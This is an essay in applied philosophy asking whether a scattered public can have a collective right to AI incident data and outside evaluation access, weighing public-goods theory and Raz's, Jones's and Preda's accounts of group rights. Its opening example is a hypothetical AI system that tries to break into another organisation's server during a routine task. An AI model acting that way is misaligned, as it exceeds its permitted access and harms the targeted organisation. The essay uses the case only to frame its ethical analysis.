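# Collective rights and duties over AI evaluation access and incident data

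## What are shared AI safety goods, and what is a right to them?

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hold much of the evidence about how their models fail because they run the internal tests, keep the security logs and employ the people who notice when something goes wrong. People who have never used one of these models may still be harmed by it, for instance when criminals use it in a cyberattack, so they have an interest in evidence that only the developer can see.

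Suppose a frontier developer discovers that one of its systems tried to break into another organisation's server during a routine task. The attempt failed, and nobody outside the company noticed. Is anyone outside the company entitled to know? Telling people may well be good policy, but an entitlement is a stronger claim. Whether the public as a group could be entitled to this information depends on what kind of good it is and what it would mean to have a right to such a good.

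An AI incident is an event in which an AI system does harm, suffers a security breach or takes an action that nobody intended. A near miss, like the failed break-in, could have caused harm but did not. Incident data are the records of incidents and near misses. An evaluation is a test of what a system can do, or tends to do, and of the risks that follow. Developers evaluate their own models and sometimes invite outsiders to evaluate them too. Evaluation access is what those outsiders need to judge the risks: the model, documents about it, staff who can answer questions, and enough time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The paper argues that if evaluators had more of all three, they would miss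 fewer dangerous capabilities, and developers would find it harder to publish only their favourable results.

The term "shared AI safety goods" covers incident data, evaluation access and safety research, each of which can help protect many people at once.

### Rivalry and excludability

Economists call a good "public" if it is non-rivalrous and non-excludable, which has little to do with whether a government or a business provides it. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's consumption takes nothing away from anyone else's, a feature Paul Samuelson described in 1954. Two people can enjoy the same symphony, but they cannot eat the same grain of rice. Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from consuming it. A landowner can keep people off the land, but someone who buys a streetlight cannot stop passers-by from using its light. The Stanford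 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives examples of all four combinations. Food is rivalrous and excludable, which makes it a private good. A film in a cinema is excludable but non-rivalrous, which makes it a "club good". Fish stocks are a common resource because they are rivalrous but hard to exclude anyone from. National defence is a public good because it is neither rivalrous nor excludable.

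Neither Samuelson nor Musgrave had AI in view. Applying their tests to it gives roughly this result:

| Good | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can someone keep others out? | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of an AI catastrophe | No | Hardly at all | Public good |
| Incident data | No | Yes, until publication | Club good, then public good |
| Safety research | No | Yes, until publication | Club good, then public good |
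| Evaluation access | Partly | Yes | Between club good and private good |

Lower catastrophic risk comes closest to the textbook case of a public good. If a developer's safeguards make a large AI-enabled attack less likely, the whole population is safer, and the developer cannot confine that benefit to its customers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a stable climate and the absence of disease. Lower risk also has a feature that Garrett Cullity calls "compulsoriness" in the Encyclopedia of Ethics entry *Public Goods* (2001), meaning that if anyone receives the good, nobody else can avoid it without excessive cost. A person who wants a more cautious world cannot buy one privately and has to live with whatever level of safety developers and governments produce.

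However, nobody can hand over lower risk directly, so people could ask only for the means to achieve it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that these means may be excludable or rivalrous even where lower risk itself is neither.

A thousand engineers can study the same incident record of a failed break-in without using it up, but the developer can also keep it on an internal server where none of them will read it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which assesses whether AI systems could count as public goods, defines a non-excludable good as one that it would be prohibitively costly to keep anyone from using, and lists knowledge among its examples. An unpublished incident record fits that definition much less well than knowledge already in circulation, because the developer can keep it secret at very little cost and outsiders may not even know it exists.

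Law and technology can also move a good from one category to another. Anyone with a receiver could listen to analogue radio, but digital technology made it easy to exclude people who had not paid. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and governments prosecute theft. A law requiring developers to publish their incident records would turn those records from a club good into a public good. Because such a law would change how the records are classified, their current classification cannot determine whether to pass it.

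Safety research is much like incident data, except that it spreads more easily. Companies can restrict findings for a while through intellectual property, but Blomquist and colleagues expect the knowledge to influence practice across the field, where open publication has been the norm. The money, computing power and specialists that the research requires, however, are both rivalrous and excludable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that there is probably too little exploratory safety research, because it has high upfront costs and large spillovers to others. Developers may have less reason than expected to withhold some of the results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, notes that certain safety advances confer minimal competitive advantage, and compares them with the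 safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. This does not apply to findings that would also help a rival build a better model.

Unlike the other goods, evaluation access is both excludable and rivalrous. The developer decides who can use the model and see the documents, and each additional evaluator uses resources that others could have used. Charnock and colleagues describe how a company has to assign employees to oversee a long evaluation and put security safeguards in place, and may have few people with the experience to do so. Computing power is also scarce. An evaluation's findings are non-rivalrous once public, so the public's stake in access is mostly indirect. Few people want to test a frontier model themselves, and a developer could not accommodate everyone who did. A public right to evaluation access would more plausibly be a right that some competent and independent party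 gets access and can report what it finds.

### What the public-good frame clarifies and obscures

The frame is most useful for explaining why a good is in short supply. Developers pay for their own safety measures while the benefits go to everyone, so companies and states are tempted to free-ride on one another's spending, as Blomquist and colleagues argue. That gives governments a reason to coordinate and spend public money. The frame also helps sort safety problems by how much cooperation they need. Common assessment standards require broad participation. Basic monitoring has to reach every country where AI is developed, because unsafe work in one can endanger the rest. One successful team might be enough for a breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

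According to the same paper, people often reasonably see AI safety as the responsibility of the leading developers and states, which supports a direct moral demand on them. That demand may lose its focus once safety is treated as a good that everyone should help provide. The paper also argues that this framing can obscure inequality, since a few countries build advanced AI while all countries face its effects. Critics of climate agreements have similarly objected to uniform duties to repair a problem that some states did far more than others to create.

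Another difficulty is that safety work and capability work overlap. Sharing better methods for interpreting what happens inside a model could help both the people who oversee it and people who want to build something riskier. This is probably less of a problem for incident data than for research. The paper lists incident response protocols and documentation standards among the kinds of work that can be separated from capabilities, and technical alignment research, the effort to make systems pursue the goals people intend, among those that cannot. It mentions "a more rights-based lens" as an alternative to treating safety as a market failure, but does not develop one.

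A market-failure argument cannot do that job by itself, as a simple case shows. Suppose Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for a good that costs 150 to produce. Since both can enjoy it once it exists, economists add the two sums together, and the good is worth producing when

r(Bob) + r(Sally) > c,

where r is the most that each would pay and c is the cost. Here 200 exceeds 150, so production would be efficient. The inequality does not identify who has to produce the good, and it does not imply that anybody wrongs Bob if the good never appears. A parade can be a public good for the people whose windows overlook the route, and few would conclude that they have a right to one.

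Even the claim that the government should pay for a public good needs further premises, all of them contested, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on public goods. People may have ill-informed preferences, most policies leave somebody worse off, and some critics object to forcing anyone to contribute. Elizabeth Anderson argues that the state should provide certain goods whether or not markets could supply enough of them, but her reasons concern equality among democratic citizens and don't follow from the two economic tests. An argument from the nature of these goods to a right needs a moral premise like hers.

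### Claims, permissions, powers and reasons of policy

What would the right add? The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four basic elements in what people call rights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives each an exact definition. The central one for present purposes is the claim:

A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it.

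An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her. Similarly, if the public has a claim-right to the record of the failed break-in, somebody, most obviously the developer, has a duty to the public to disclose it. Without that duty, the public has no claim-right, however valuable disclosure might be.

A person has a privilege, or permission, to do something if she has no duty not to do it. A researcher may have a privilege to probe a model that is already on sale and to publish what she finds, but this does not oblige the developer to help her. A power is the ability to change someone's duties, permissions or powers. If a regulator has the power to order disclosure, the developer may have no duty to disclose until the regulator uses it. A person has an immunity when others lack such a power over her. An engineer has this immunity if no employment contract can remove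 her permission to report a danger. The public could benefit a good deal from such privileges, powers and immunities without having any claim of its own.

A government might require disclosure purely as a matter of public policy, because it expects fewer accidents, and drop the requirement if the cost turns out too high. Most philosophers think rights resist that kind of trade-off to some degree. Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps because they hold even when overriding them would serve some social aim.

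There are also duties that nobody in particular can claim. Rich people may have a duty to give to charity, but they don't owe it to any specific person, so someone who gives nothing acts wrongly without wronging anyone in particular. Breaking a duty owed to someone is more serious in this respect, because it wrongs that person and normally calls for apology and compensation. One can therefore consistently hold that the developer ought to disclose the break-in but that its silence doesn't wrong the public. The philosopher Cornell thinks a person can be wronged even when no duty was owed to them. His example is a person who overhears a lie meant for someone else, acts on it and comes to harm. If he is right, a bystander who relied on a developer's false assurance to its customers might have a complaint without having had a claim-right to the truth.

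Rights also differ in where they come from. A legal right exists because a legal system recognises it, while a moral right rests on moral reasons and can exist where the law is silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* points out that if groups could have only legal rights, nobody could protest that the law had failed to recognise one. A person who asserts a public right to incident data in a country with no disclosure law is therefore making a moral claim and offering it as a reason to change the law. Conversely, once a generally just legal system has given a group a right, violating it may also wrong the group morally. But a statute that requires developers to report incidents to an agency does not by itself give the public a right to read the reports, because whether the public has that right depends on whom the duty is owed to.

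### Choice and interest

On the choice theory, also called the will theory, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty. H. L. A. Hart described the right-holder as "a small scale sovereign". Someone who receives a promise has a right, on this view, because she can release the promisor or hold him to his word. The theory accounts for the authority that rights seem to confer, but it has trouble with rights that no one can waive, such as the right not to be enslaved, and with the rights of infants, who cannot control anyone's duties. An unorganised public presents a similar problem because it has no procedure for allowing a developer to keep a near miss secret or for insisting on disclosure. A legislature or a regulator could make that choice, though a choice theorist might then say that the right belongs to that body rather than to the public.

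The interest theory bases rights on what is good for the right-holder. In Joseph Raz's version, someone has a right if, other things being equal, an aspect of that person's well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. Infants can have rights on this view, as can anyone else whom an AI system might harm. The difficulty is that even a strong interest may not be sufficient. You may care very much that the lottery pays out on your spouse's winning ticket, yet you have no right that it does. In other cases, the holder's own interest looks too weak to explain a right that most people accept. Raz grounds a journalist's right to protect sources largely in the public's interest in independent media, but Frances Kamm objects that the journalist's own interest is then insufficient for the duty. The same objection would apply to an outside evaluator whose right of access rested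 on the public's need for the findings, which is a reason to ask whether the public itself holds the right. But any one person's interest in a single record of a failed break-in is small, probably too small to put a company under a duty. Raz's account of collective rights addresses this problem by allowing the interests of many people to jointly justify a duty that no one person's interest would.

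## Can a scattered public hold a right that none of its members holds alone?

The people whom a frontier model might harm are mostly strangers to one another, with no membership list and no office that a developer could contact. Their combined interests might be a strong enough reason to put the developer under a duty, as Raz suggests, but a right also needs a holder, and many philosophers doubt that a crowd of strangers can be one.

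A group right is a right that a group holds as a group. Rights that come with membership usually belong to the individual members. A student may use the university library because she belongs to the university, but a librarian who turns her away infringes her right, not the university's. A nation's right to govern itself is a group right, since it isn't the sum of its citizens' rights to run their own lives.

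Peter Jones, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on group rights, divides theories of such rights by who or what holds the right. On the corporate conception, the group holds it as a single entity with its own moral standing. On the collective conception, the individual members hold it together. The labels are Jones's own, and several philosophers who defend what he calls corporate rights call them collective rights.

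### Groups with a standing of their own

Peter French separates aggregates from conglomerates. An aggregate is a mere collection, such as the people waiting at a bus stop, and any right we ascribe to it reduces to the rights of the people in it. A conglomerate, such as the Red Cross or a business corporation, remains the same organisation when its members change. Corlett (1994), in *The Problem of Collective Moral Rights*, lists the features French uses to tell them apart. A conglomerate has procedures for making decisions. It generally enforces stricter standards of conduct than the wider community does, and its members fill defined roles that give them powers over one another. Because such a group can form plans and change them in response to ethical criticism, French counts it as a moral person with rights and responsibilities.

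Christian List and Philip Pettit also start from agency. They count a group as an agent if it can form beliefs and desires, act on them and keep them reasonably consistent. A robot might meet these conditions without having any rights, so they add that a right-holder must be able to take on obligations to others and to claim what others owe it. States, churches and companies pass this test. But List and Pettit think something is good only if it is good for individual people or other sentient beings, so they would give these groups fewer rights than human beings have.

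Dwight Newman's requirements are weaker. His "collectivities" must have interests of their own, beyond the sum of their members' interests, but they needn't be agents in the way a company is. A collectivity has central values and a structure that distinguishes its members from everyone else. Cultural groups and hockey teams can qualify, as can corporations and churches. A mere set of people doesn't qualify, because it becomes a different set whenever its membership changes.

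Nations are harder to classify. The Poles lost their independence for long periods and the Kurds have no state, yet people commonly think of each as one nation that persists across generations. In *Individual and Collective Rights*, Seymour (2025) defends a corporate view of peoples, which he takes from John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples*, and complains that Raz and Jones treat moral individualism almost as a religious principle. Even if he is right, a people usually shares a history or a language, and those whom an AI system endangers may share neither.

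None of these tests was designed with AI in mind. Under them, an AI developer easily qualifies as a holder of rights because it is a business corporation, but the public it may endanger does not.

### Rights that people hold together

The collective conception avoids this result because it doesn't require the public to be an entity. Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*, holds that an individual can have rights if his well-being has ultimate value, meaning value that doesn't derive from anything else. Each member of a scattered public has well-being of that kind, so if the members hold the right jointly, the group needs no separate moral standing.

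Jones illustrates this with a city where heavy traffic endangers pedestrians and a network of walkways would let them move about safely. One pedestrian's interest in the walkways is too small to oblige the city authorities to build them, but the interest that all the pedestrians share may well be enough. If it is, the pedestrians have a collective right to the walkways. Jones claims only that they could have this right, even though they have no organisation and nothing in common beyond wanting to cross the city safely. He sees no reason to require any tie except that shared interest, although Raz's wording suggests that people must already belong to a group before they can have a collective right.

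The example also shows that the good a group right protects need not be communal. Some philosophers have looked for group rights chiefly among communal goods, such as friendships and team games, which are worth having only with other people. But a walkway would be useful to a person even if nobody else used it, and so would a warning about a dangerous AI system.

The table applies these views to the groups that might claim a right to incident data. "Yes" means the group could hold such a right if the interest behind it were strong enough.

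| Candidate holder | Corporate right, if holders must be agents (French, List and Pettit) | Corporate right, if holders need interests of their own (Newman) | Collective right (Raz, Jones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Yes | Yes | No, though its citizens could hold one together |
| A people | Only if it can make decisions as a body | Probably | Yes |
| The users of an AI system | No, unless they form an association | No, unless they form an association | Yes |
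| Everyone exposed to its risks | No | No | Yes |
| Humanity | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the duty falls on a company and not on its staff |

A state is the easiest holder to identify, but its interests can differ from those of the people who live in it. Jones makes a similar point about a football club, which has an interest in winning and therefore in dropping a player who is out of form, however much he wants to play. A state might likewise prefer to keep an incident secret from its rivals when its residents would be safer if everyone knew. If the state holds the right, the right protects the state's interest.

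The users of a system are too narrow a group because non-users are also at risk, and a single people is too narrow because the harm may cross borders. "Everyone exposed to the risk" fits better. This group closely resembles Jones's pedestrians, since membership depends on exposure to the danger. Its boundaries are vague, and for some failures it may include nearly all of humanity.

It is hard to see who could owe a duty to a group this large. Preda (2013), in *Group Rights and Shared Interests*, a critique of the collective conception, points out that people cannot jointly hold a right against members of their own group, because each of those members would then hold a right against himself. A developer's engineers are probably exposed to the same risks as everyone else, which would make them members of the group. The problem disappears if the company owes the duty, since a company isn't one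 of the people at risk. This treats the developer as a single entity and the public as many individuals, which is consistent as long as one doesn't claim that every group must be understood in the same way. Jones allows that some group rights may be corporate and others collective.

### Incident data and Raz's three conditions

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz says that a collective right exists when three conditions hold:

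1. Some aspect of human beings' interests justifies holding somebody to be under a duty.
2. The interests are those that individuals have, as members of a group, in a public good, and they have a right to that good because it serves those interests.
3. No single member's interest in the good is enough to justify the duty.

In the failed break-in, people have an interest in not being harmed by a kind of failure that somebody has already seen. To satisfy the first condition, this interest must do more than make disclosure a good idea. Raz accepts that an action may serve someone's interest, and even be praiseworthy, without being a duty. He also requires the action to make a significant difference to the interest. Publishing the record might do so if other developers' systems had the same flaw and could cause serious damage through it, but would not if the record described a harmless error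 that every developer already knew about. The first condition therefore supports a right to information about serious failures much better than a right to everything in a company's logs.

Raz gives a similar example. He thinks the old right to take part in politics has come to require governments to publish their plans, and later the reasons for their decisions, because states now have enormous bureaucracies. English law imposed no such duty when he wrote, so he called it a moral duty and said the right gave Parliament or the courts grounds to make it law. People's interest in their own safety is even older, and one could argue that it calls for a new duty of disclosure now that a few companies hold most of the evidence about a new source of danger. This extends Raz's reasoning from governments to private companies, which don't act in the public's name, so it needs a further argument for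 why companies in particular should carry the burden.

An interest can also support one duty without supporting another. *Raz on Rights* gives the example of a right to be a parent, which may forbid others to stop someone from having children but doesn't oblige anybody to provide a child. Similarly, the public's interest might require a developer to explain what failed and how, without requiring it to release the model or the full technical record.

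Incident data meets the second condition less obviously, but it does meet it, because the test is the form in which the group would receive the good, and a published record would be a public good. An unpublished record is excludable and so isn't yet a public good, but the walkways aren't one before the city builds them either, and the authorities could put turnstiles on them afterwards. Evaluation access doesn't fit so well, so the public's collective right would have to be to the findings, or to the lower risk that follows from them, with access as the means.

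Most people easily satisfy the third condition, since one stranger's interest in a single near miss is tiny. But an organisation whose server the system attacked may need the record to check whether it left anything behind, and that interest may be enough by itself to put the developer under a duty. The same could be true of someone whom an incident has already injured. Such parties may have rights of their own, which leaves the collective right for the many people who have only a small stake in any particular record.

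### How many people does it take?

A worked example shows how small stakes could add up to a duty. The figures are invented, and money stands for moral weight, so that 1 dollar of burden on a developer counts as much as 1 dollar of benefit to a member of the public. Suppose that disclosing the record would cost the developer 2 million dollars, and that disclosure is worth 50 cents to each person exposed to the risk. If their interests can simply be added, they justify a duty when

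n × w > c,

where n is the number of people, w is the weight of each person's interest and c is the burden of disclosure.

One person's interest of 50 cents is far less than 2 million dollars, so nobody has an individual right to the record on this basis. The combined interest of 3 million people is 1.5 million dollars, which is still too little, while that of 10 million people is 5 million dollars, which is enough. The combined interest reaches 2 million dollars at 4 million people.

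This matches Raz's view that the size of a group affects both whether it has a right and how strong the right is. The right of 10 million people would survive if the cost of disclosure doubled to 4 million dollars, but not if it tripled. If the developer found a way to publish a shorter account for 1 million dollars, 3 million people could have a right to that account, though they have no right to the full record.

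For Raz, rights in general depend partly on the burden they place on others. If conflicting considerations completely defeat someone's interest, he has no right, and if they defeat it only in some circumstances, he has a general right that doesn't apply in those circumstances. A right to free speech, for instance, doesn't include a right to libel people. The number of people also matters in less artificial cases, such as Jones's example of a linguistic minority that wants public services in its own language. Given what such services cost, he thinks it would be implausible to ignore how many speakers there are.

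The formula looks much like the one for Bob and Sally, whose combined willingness to pay made a public good worth producing. But willingness to pay depends partly on wealth, so a millionaire who was mildly curious about the record could count for more than a poor person whom the flaw might ruin. Here, w stands for the moral importance of a person's interest, which doesn't increase with wealth. Even so, the arithmetic establishes at most that the developer has a duty, not that it owes this duty to the 10 million people as a group.

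### Do shared interests make a rights-holder?

Preda asks what sharing is supposed to add to interests that are too weak on their own. She finds it mysterious how sharing could make each interest weightier. Comparing the group to an orchestra, which produces more than the separate sounds of its instruments, does not explain how. An orchestra's instruments play different parts that a composer has fitted together, whereas people who share an interest are more like an orchestra in which everyone plays the same note, so together they only make it louder. If a new and weightier interest did emerge above those of the members, it would belong to the group itself, which brings back the corporate conception.

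The alternative is that each interest stays as weak as before and sharing only adds more of them, as in the worked example. Preda accepts that this could justify a duty. She says it isn't implausible that we should save many people from paralysis before saving one person's life, even though that person has more at stake than each of them. But she denies that the duty has to correspond to a group right, and she gives two main reasons.

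One objection concerns the order of explanation. Interest theorists want rights to come before duties and explain them. H. L. A. Hart had objected that if a right-holder is merely someone who benefits from a duty, we could describe everything in terms of duties and stop talking about rights. Preda would say that in the example, we first work out whether the total is large enough to justify a duty and only then conclude that there is a right, so the right seems to follow from the duty rather than explain it.

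Raz has a fairly good answer to this. He treats a right as an intermediate conclusion between people's interests and the duties of others, and he thinks one can know that a right exists before knowing exactly what it requires or of whom. The 10 million people have a combined interest worth 5 million dollars before anyone has decided what the developer must do. The same interest could later support a duty to correct the published record, or to warn people when the flaw reappears in another model. The problem also arises for individuals, because on Raz's theory a single person's interest must be weighty enough to justify a duty before it gives her a right. Preda herself says that her criticism applies to the theory more generally.

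Her other, stronger reason is that the people whose interests justify a right are not always the people who hold it, as the journalist's right to protect her sources shows. In a class action, it may take many people's interests to establish a breach of duty, yet each claimant has his own right. So even if it takes millions of people's interests to justify disclosure, that doesn't prove that those people hold a single right together. Preda thinks that scattered groups such as women or travellers have no moral rights as groups, though their members may have individual rights that reflect what they share.

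Corlett had suggested a reply almost 20 years earlier. He sees no obvious reason why interests that members have individually couldn't support a right that they hold only together. He also thinks unorganised groups, like infants, may have rights if their interests are sufficient to impose a duty on others. Disclosure also differs from the journalist's case. The public benefits from a journalist's right because she controls whether to reveal her source, but it needs no intermediary to benefit from a published incident record. If the developer has to publish that record entirely for the sake of the people at risk, those people are the natural candidates for being owed the duty.

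This makes a collective right possible, but not the only reasonable interpretation. The developer might instead owe a separate duty to each of the 10 million, or have a duty that it owes to no one in particular. Choosing the collective interpretation requires a reason beyond the total, such as the fact that the developer can't disclose the record to the public in 10 million separate pieces. Preda also allows for a collective conception that doesn't derive rights from individual interests. Her argument may not apply to that conception, but she doubts that anybody has explained how it would justify a right.

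### When the membership keeps changing

Newman raises a different problem. If the members of a group hold a right jointly, the holder changes whenever the membership does. A football club remains the same club when it signs a new striker, but the people exposed to an AI system's risks don't belong to any organization that stays the same as people are born and die. Preda draws the awkward conclusion that if a group of cyclists jointly holds a right to a cycle path, the right should vanish when one of them moves away and shouldn't extend to a newcomer who buys a bicycle.

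Her conclusion follows from her view of joint holding, which she compares to several people lifting a heavy piece of furniture when each person's effort is necessary. But suppose ten people lift a sofa that four could lift. They still lift it together, though any one of them could let go without the others dropping it. The 10 million people in the worked example are in that position, since 4 million would almost be enough. If 20,000 of them died in a month and 25,000 babies were born, the combined interest would rise from 5 million dollars to 5,002,500, and the developer would have the same duty as before. Raz requires that no member's interest be sufficient by itself, but not that every member's interest be necessary.

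Jones accepts that the right's holder changes with the group's membership, but doubts that this matters much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that cultural, linguistic and religious groups are also "shifting amorphous entities", and that changes in their membership may have little practical effect as long as the members' interests remain reasonably continuous. People's interest in avoiding serious harm from AI systems is unlikely to change much from one month to the next.

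Newman's point still raises two problems. First, near the threshold, a right could depend on a single life. With 4,000,001 people, the combined interest is 50 cents more than the cost of disclosure. If one of them dies, the right disappears, although nothing has changed for the developer or for anyone else. Real interests don't have exact prices, so nobody would notice when this happened, but it is strange that it could happen at all. Second, it is unclear how many rights there are. Any 5 million of the 10 million people have enough combined interest to justify the duty, so they might hold a second right alongside the first. A defender can sensibly reply that the right belongs to everyone who shares the interest and to no smaller group, but that rule doesn't follow from adding up interests.

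The objection is most serious when a lot of time passes. Suppose a developer hides a dangerous incident and the truth comes out 80 years later, when almost everyone who was at risk has died. A nation wronged 80 years earlier could still demand an apology because people regard it as the same nation. But the public by then is a different set of people, and on the collective conception it's hard to see how they could inherit the complaint. They could object only to the harm the secrecy does to them now.

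### Can small interests override one person's?

The third objection is about fairness to individuals. On Dworkin's view, rights can prevail over larger sums of interests, yet a collective right seems to rest on such a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Denise Réaume and Yael Tamir among those who resist deriving rights in this way. Corlett's requirements for a good theory of collective rights include a related one, respect for the separateness of persons. This is the idea that each person has only one life and that a benefit to someone else doesn't make up for losing it. He warns against letting a country's right to peace and security always defeat one individual's right to free speech.

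The worked example can produce this kind of unfairness. Suppose that the incident record contains a user's private messages, and that publishing them would ruin her career. If that harm is weighted at 1 million dollars, the total burden of disclosure rises to 3 million. The public's interest is still 5 million, so under the formula, her messages should be published. A larger group would make this worse. If 8 billion people each had a 50-cent interest, the total would be 4 billion dollars, enough to outweigh almost any harm that disclosure could do to one person.

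Adding up interests is not in itself a problem for Raz. He says there is "nothing essentially non-aggregative about rights" and that a right need not be important, since some rights are trivial. A collective right to incident data could therefore be genuine and still be outweighed. But that doesn't help the user, because the public's total interest outweighs the user's here.

A better reply is to limit what may go into the sum. Most people who believe in a nation's right to govern itself think individual human rights limit that right. A collective right to incident data could have similar limits. The developer's 2 million dollars would be weighed against the public benefit as an ordinary cost, while the user's privacy would restrict what the developer may publish. The developer could then remove her messages and release the rest. Her interest might still give way in an extreme case, but not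 merely because enough people each stood to gain 50 cents. The collective conception has one advantage over the corporate conception here, because it doesn't introduce a group with its own interests that could compete with those of its members. The user is one of the people exposed to the risk, and she has the same standing as the others.

Raz's requirement of a significant difference suggests that some benefits are too slight to support a duty, and 50 cents may be one of them. A defender could respond by considering disclosure as a general practice. If a developer had 200 serious incidents to report, each worth 50 cents to each person and each costing 2 million dollars to disclose, each person's interest in the whole series would be worth 100 dollars. The developer would face a cost of 400 million dollars. The threshold would still be 4 million people, but each of them would have a more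 noticeable interest. It would then be more natural to speak of a right to a system of disclosure, from which a claim to any particular record would follow.

The 50 cents may also be an average over rare but severe losses. Suppose that disclosure would spare each of the 10 million people a one-in-2-million chance of losing something worth 1 million dollars. The expected benefit to each person is still 50 cents, but on average five people would avoid a disaster. Comparing their losses with the developer's costs is different from letting a crowd's trivial wishes override one person's serious interest. This is probably the best answer to the worry about adding up small interests, at least where the danger is rare and severe, but it doesn't explain which individual interests should be exempt from the sum. Raz's three conditions don't settle that either, so the defender needs a separate account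 of individual rights. The answer also weakens the case for thinking that the right must belong to a group, because each of the five people would have a serious complaint of their own, even though nobody can say in advance who they are.

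## Would individual rights be enough?

If each of those five people would have a serious complaint of her own, the public may not need a collective right. Perhaps everyone exposed to an AI system's risks has a personal right to the relevant safety information, just as everyone has a personal right not to be poisoned. We could then stop asking who belongs to the group and whether it can hold a right.

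### The individualist case

Michael Hartney defends "value-individualism", the view that "only lives of individual human beings have ultimate value". He thinks a community or a company matters because of what it contributes to people's lives, and he infers that groups can't have moral rights. If he is right, anyone who talks about the public's right to AI incident data is either wrongly treating the public as a being with a welfare of its own or speaking loosely about claims that belong to individuals.

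James Griffin examines, case by case, rights that people commonly ascribe to groups. He usually finds that the right either doesn't exist or reduces to individual rights. His approach suggests testing a public right to incident data by listing every individual's claims to safety, information and compensation, then checking whether the public right would cover anything they don't.

Hartney's premise doesn't rule out a collective right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scepticism like his mostly targets the corporate conception, and that someone who thinks only individuals matter can still accept rights that individuals hold jointly. Griffin's test is harder to pass, because it requires showing what a joint right would add.

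### Clean air and shared languages

Denise Réaume defends group rights, but she concedes to individualists that a right to a public good need not belong to a group. Clean air is a standard example of a public good, yet an industrialist who pollutes a town's air seems to violate the right of each resident, not a right of the town.

Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, reaches the same conclusion by separating three ways a good can involve other people. It takes many people to produce a collective good, many people can enjoy a public good at once, and nobody can enjoy a common good alone. Clean air may be both collective and public, but individuals can still hold a right to it. The need for joint action affects only what the right costs and who should bear the duty, which will often be the state.

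Raz is more doubtful. He thinks individuals are unlikely to have rights to public goods, because one person's interest is seldom enough to justify the duty. Whether it is enough depends largely on what the duty requires. A woman's interest in her own lungs could justify a duty not to poison the air she breathes, but probably not a duty to rebuild her city's transport system so that the air improves. A duty to publish incident data falls between these two. The developer has to act, not just refrain from harm, but it already has the record, and publishing it is less of a burden than rebuilding a transport system.

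Réaume thinks that group rights are rights to "participatory goods", her name for goods that people can enjoy only together, such as a shared language. According to Goemans's *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, Réaume argues that no individual's interest in such a good is strong enough to justify a right to its core. If I had a right to a living language, other people would have to speak it with me.

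In *Rights and Participatory Goods* (2005), Morauta denies that only groups can have these rights and describes two kinds that an individual could hold. A conditional right is a right to take part in the activity if enough others choose to. It works like the right to marry, which doesn't oblige anyone to marry you. An actualization right is a stronger right that the activity take place. In Morauta's example, a jazz trio's trumpeter is exhausted and has only a borrowed instrument, but he plays because he has obligations to the others, and the session goes well. Another member could have had a right that he play. Friendship may be different, because it may require people to take part willingly. Marmor's worry about common goods is moral rather than logical. People can usually enjoy such goods only among others who share the values behind them, and a liberal society should rarely oblige anyone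 to hold a value.

Whoever is right about languages, safety data is more like clean air, because one person can benefit from it alone, as with Jones's walkways. Morauta defines a participatory good as a joint activity that is valuable even if it produces nothing further. Developers might exchange incident records, but the exchange would have no value if it never prevented any harm. The individualist can therefore treat incident data much as Réaume treats clean air.

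Morauta offers a solution to the remaining problem of how one person's tiny interest could put a company under a duty. In his version of the interest theory, a right must serve its holder's interests, but other people's interests can help justify it. A parent who cares for a severely disabled child may have a right to government support, even if her own interest would not be enough without the child's. On this version, each of the 10 million people in the earlier example, with only a 50-cent interest in the record, could have an individual right to it because disclosure serves them all and their combined interest justifies the cost.

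This may be too generous. The parent has a large stake of her own, whereas each member of the public's own interest would supply only one ten-millionth of the justification for her right. Raz's formulation rules out such a right by requiring the holder's own interest to be sufficient. But Morauta's view is coherent, and if it is correct, we don't have to accept a collective right just because each person's stake is small.

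### Does a tiny risk wrong anyone?

An individualist might instead argue that each person has more than 50 cents at stake, because she has a right not to be exposed to a risk of death by others. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* starts with a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, so he suffers no injury or fear. Yet the man seems to have violated the sleeper's rights, and a bystander could justifiably have used force to stop him.

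Such a right might protect a nonmaterial interest in autonomy. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, thinks that imposing a risk always affects this interest. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, he compares imposing a risk to laying traps where someone might walk, which reduces her options even if she never steps on one. The reviewer isn't convinced that risk reduces autonomy, and the doubt is more serious for a risk of one in ten million, which leaves almost every path open. Still, the analogy suggests why secrecy might matter, because someone who knows where a trap is can walk around it.

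A right against all risk would also forbid too much. Making toast creates a minute risk of a fire that kills a neighbour. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, discusses the charge that such a right would rule out all ordinary activities. The obvious remedy is a threshold below which risks don't count, but Smith describes two cases in which it fails:

- A man picks one of 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, and fires it at someone for fun. With six chambers, the risk is 1 in 600,000, which is below a threshold of 1 in 500,000. It still seems outrageous.
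- A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his neighbour, or in a river, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people. A threshold between those two figures would favour the river, although someone is far more likely to come to harm there.

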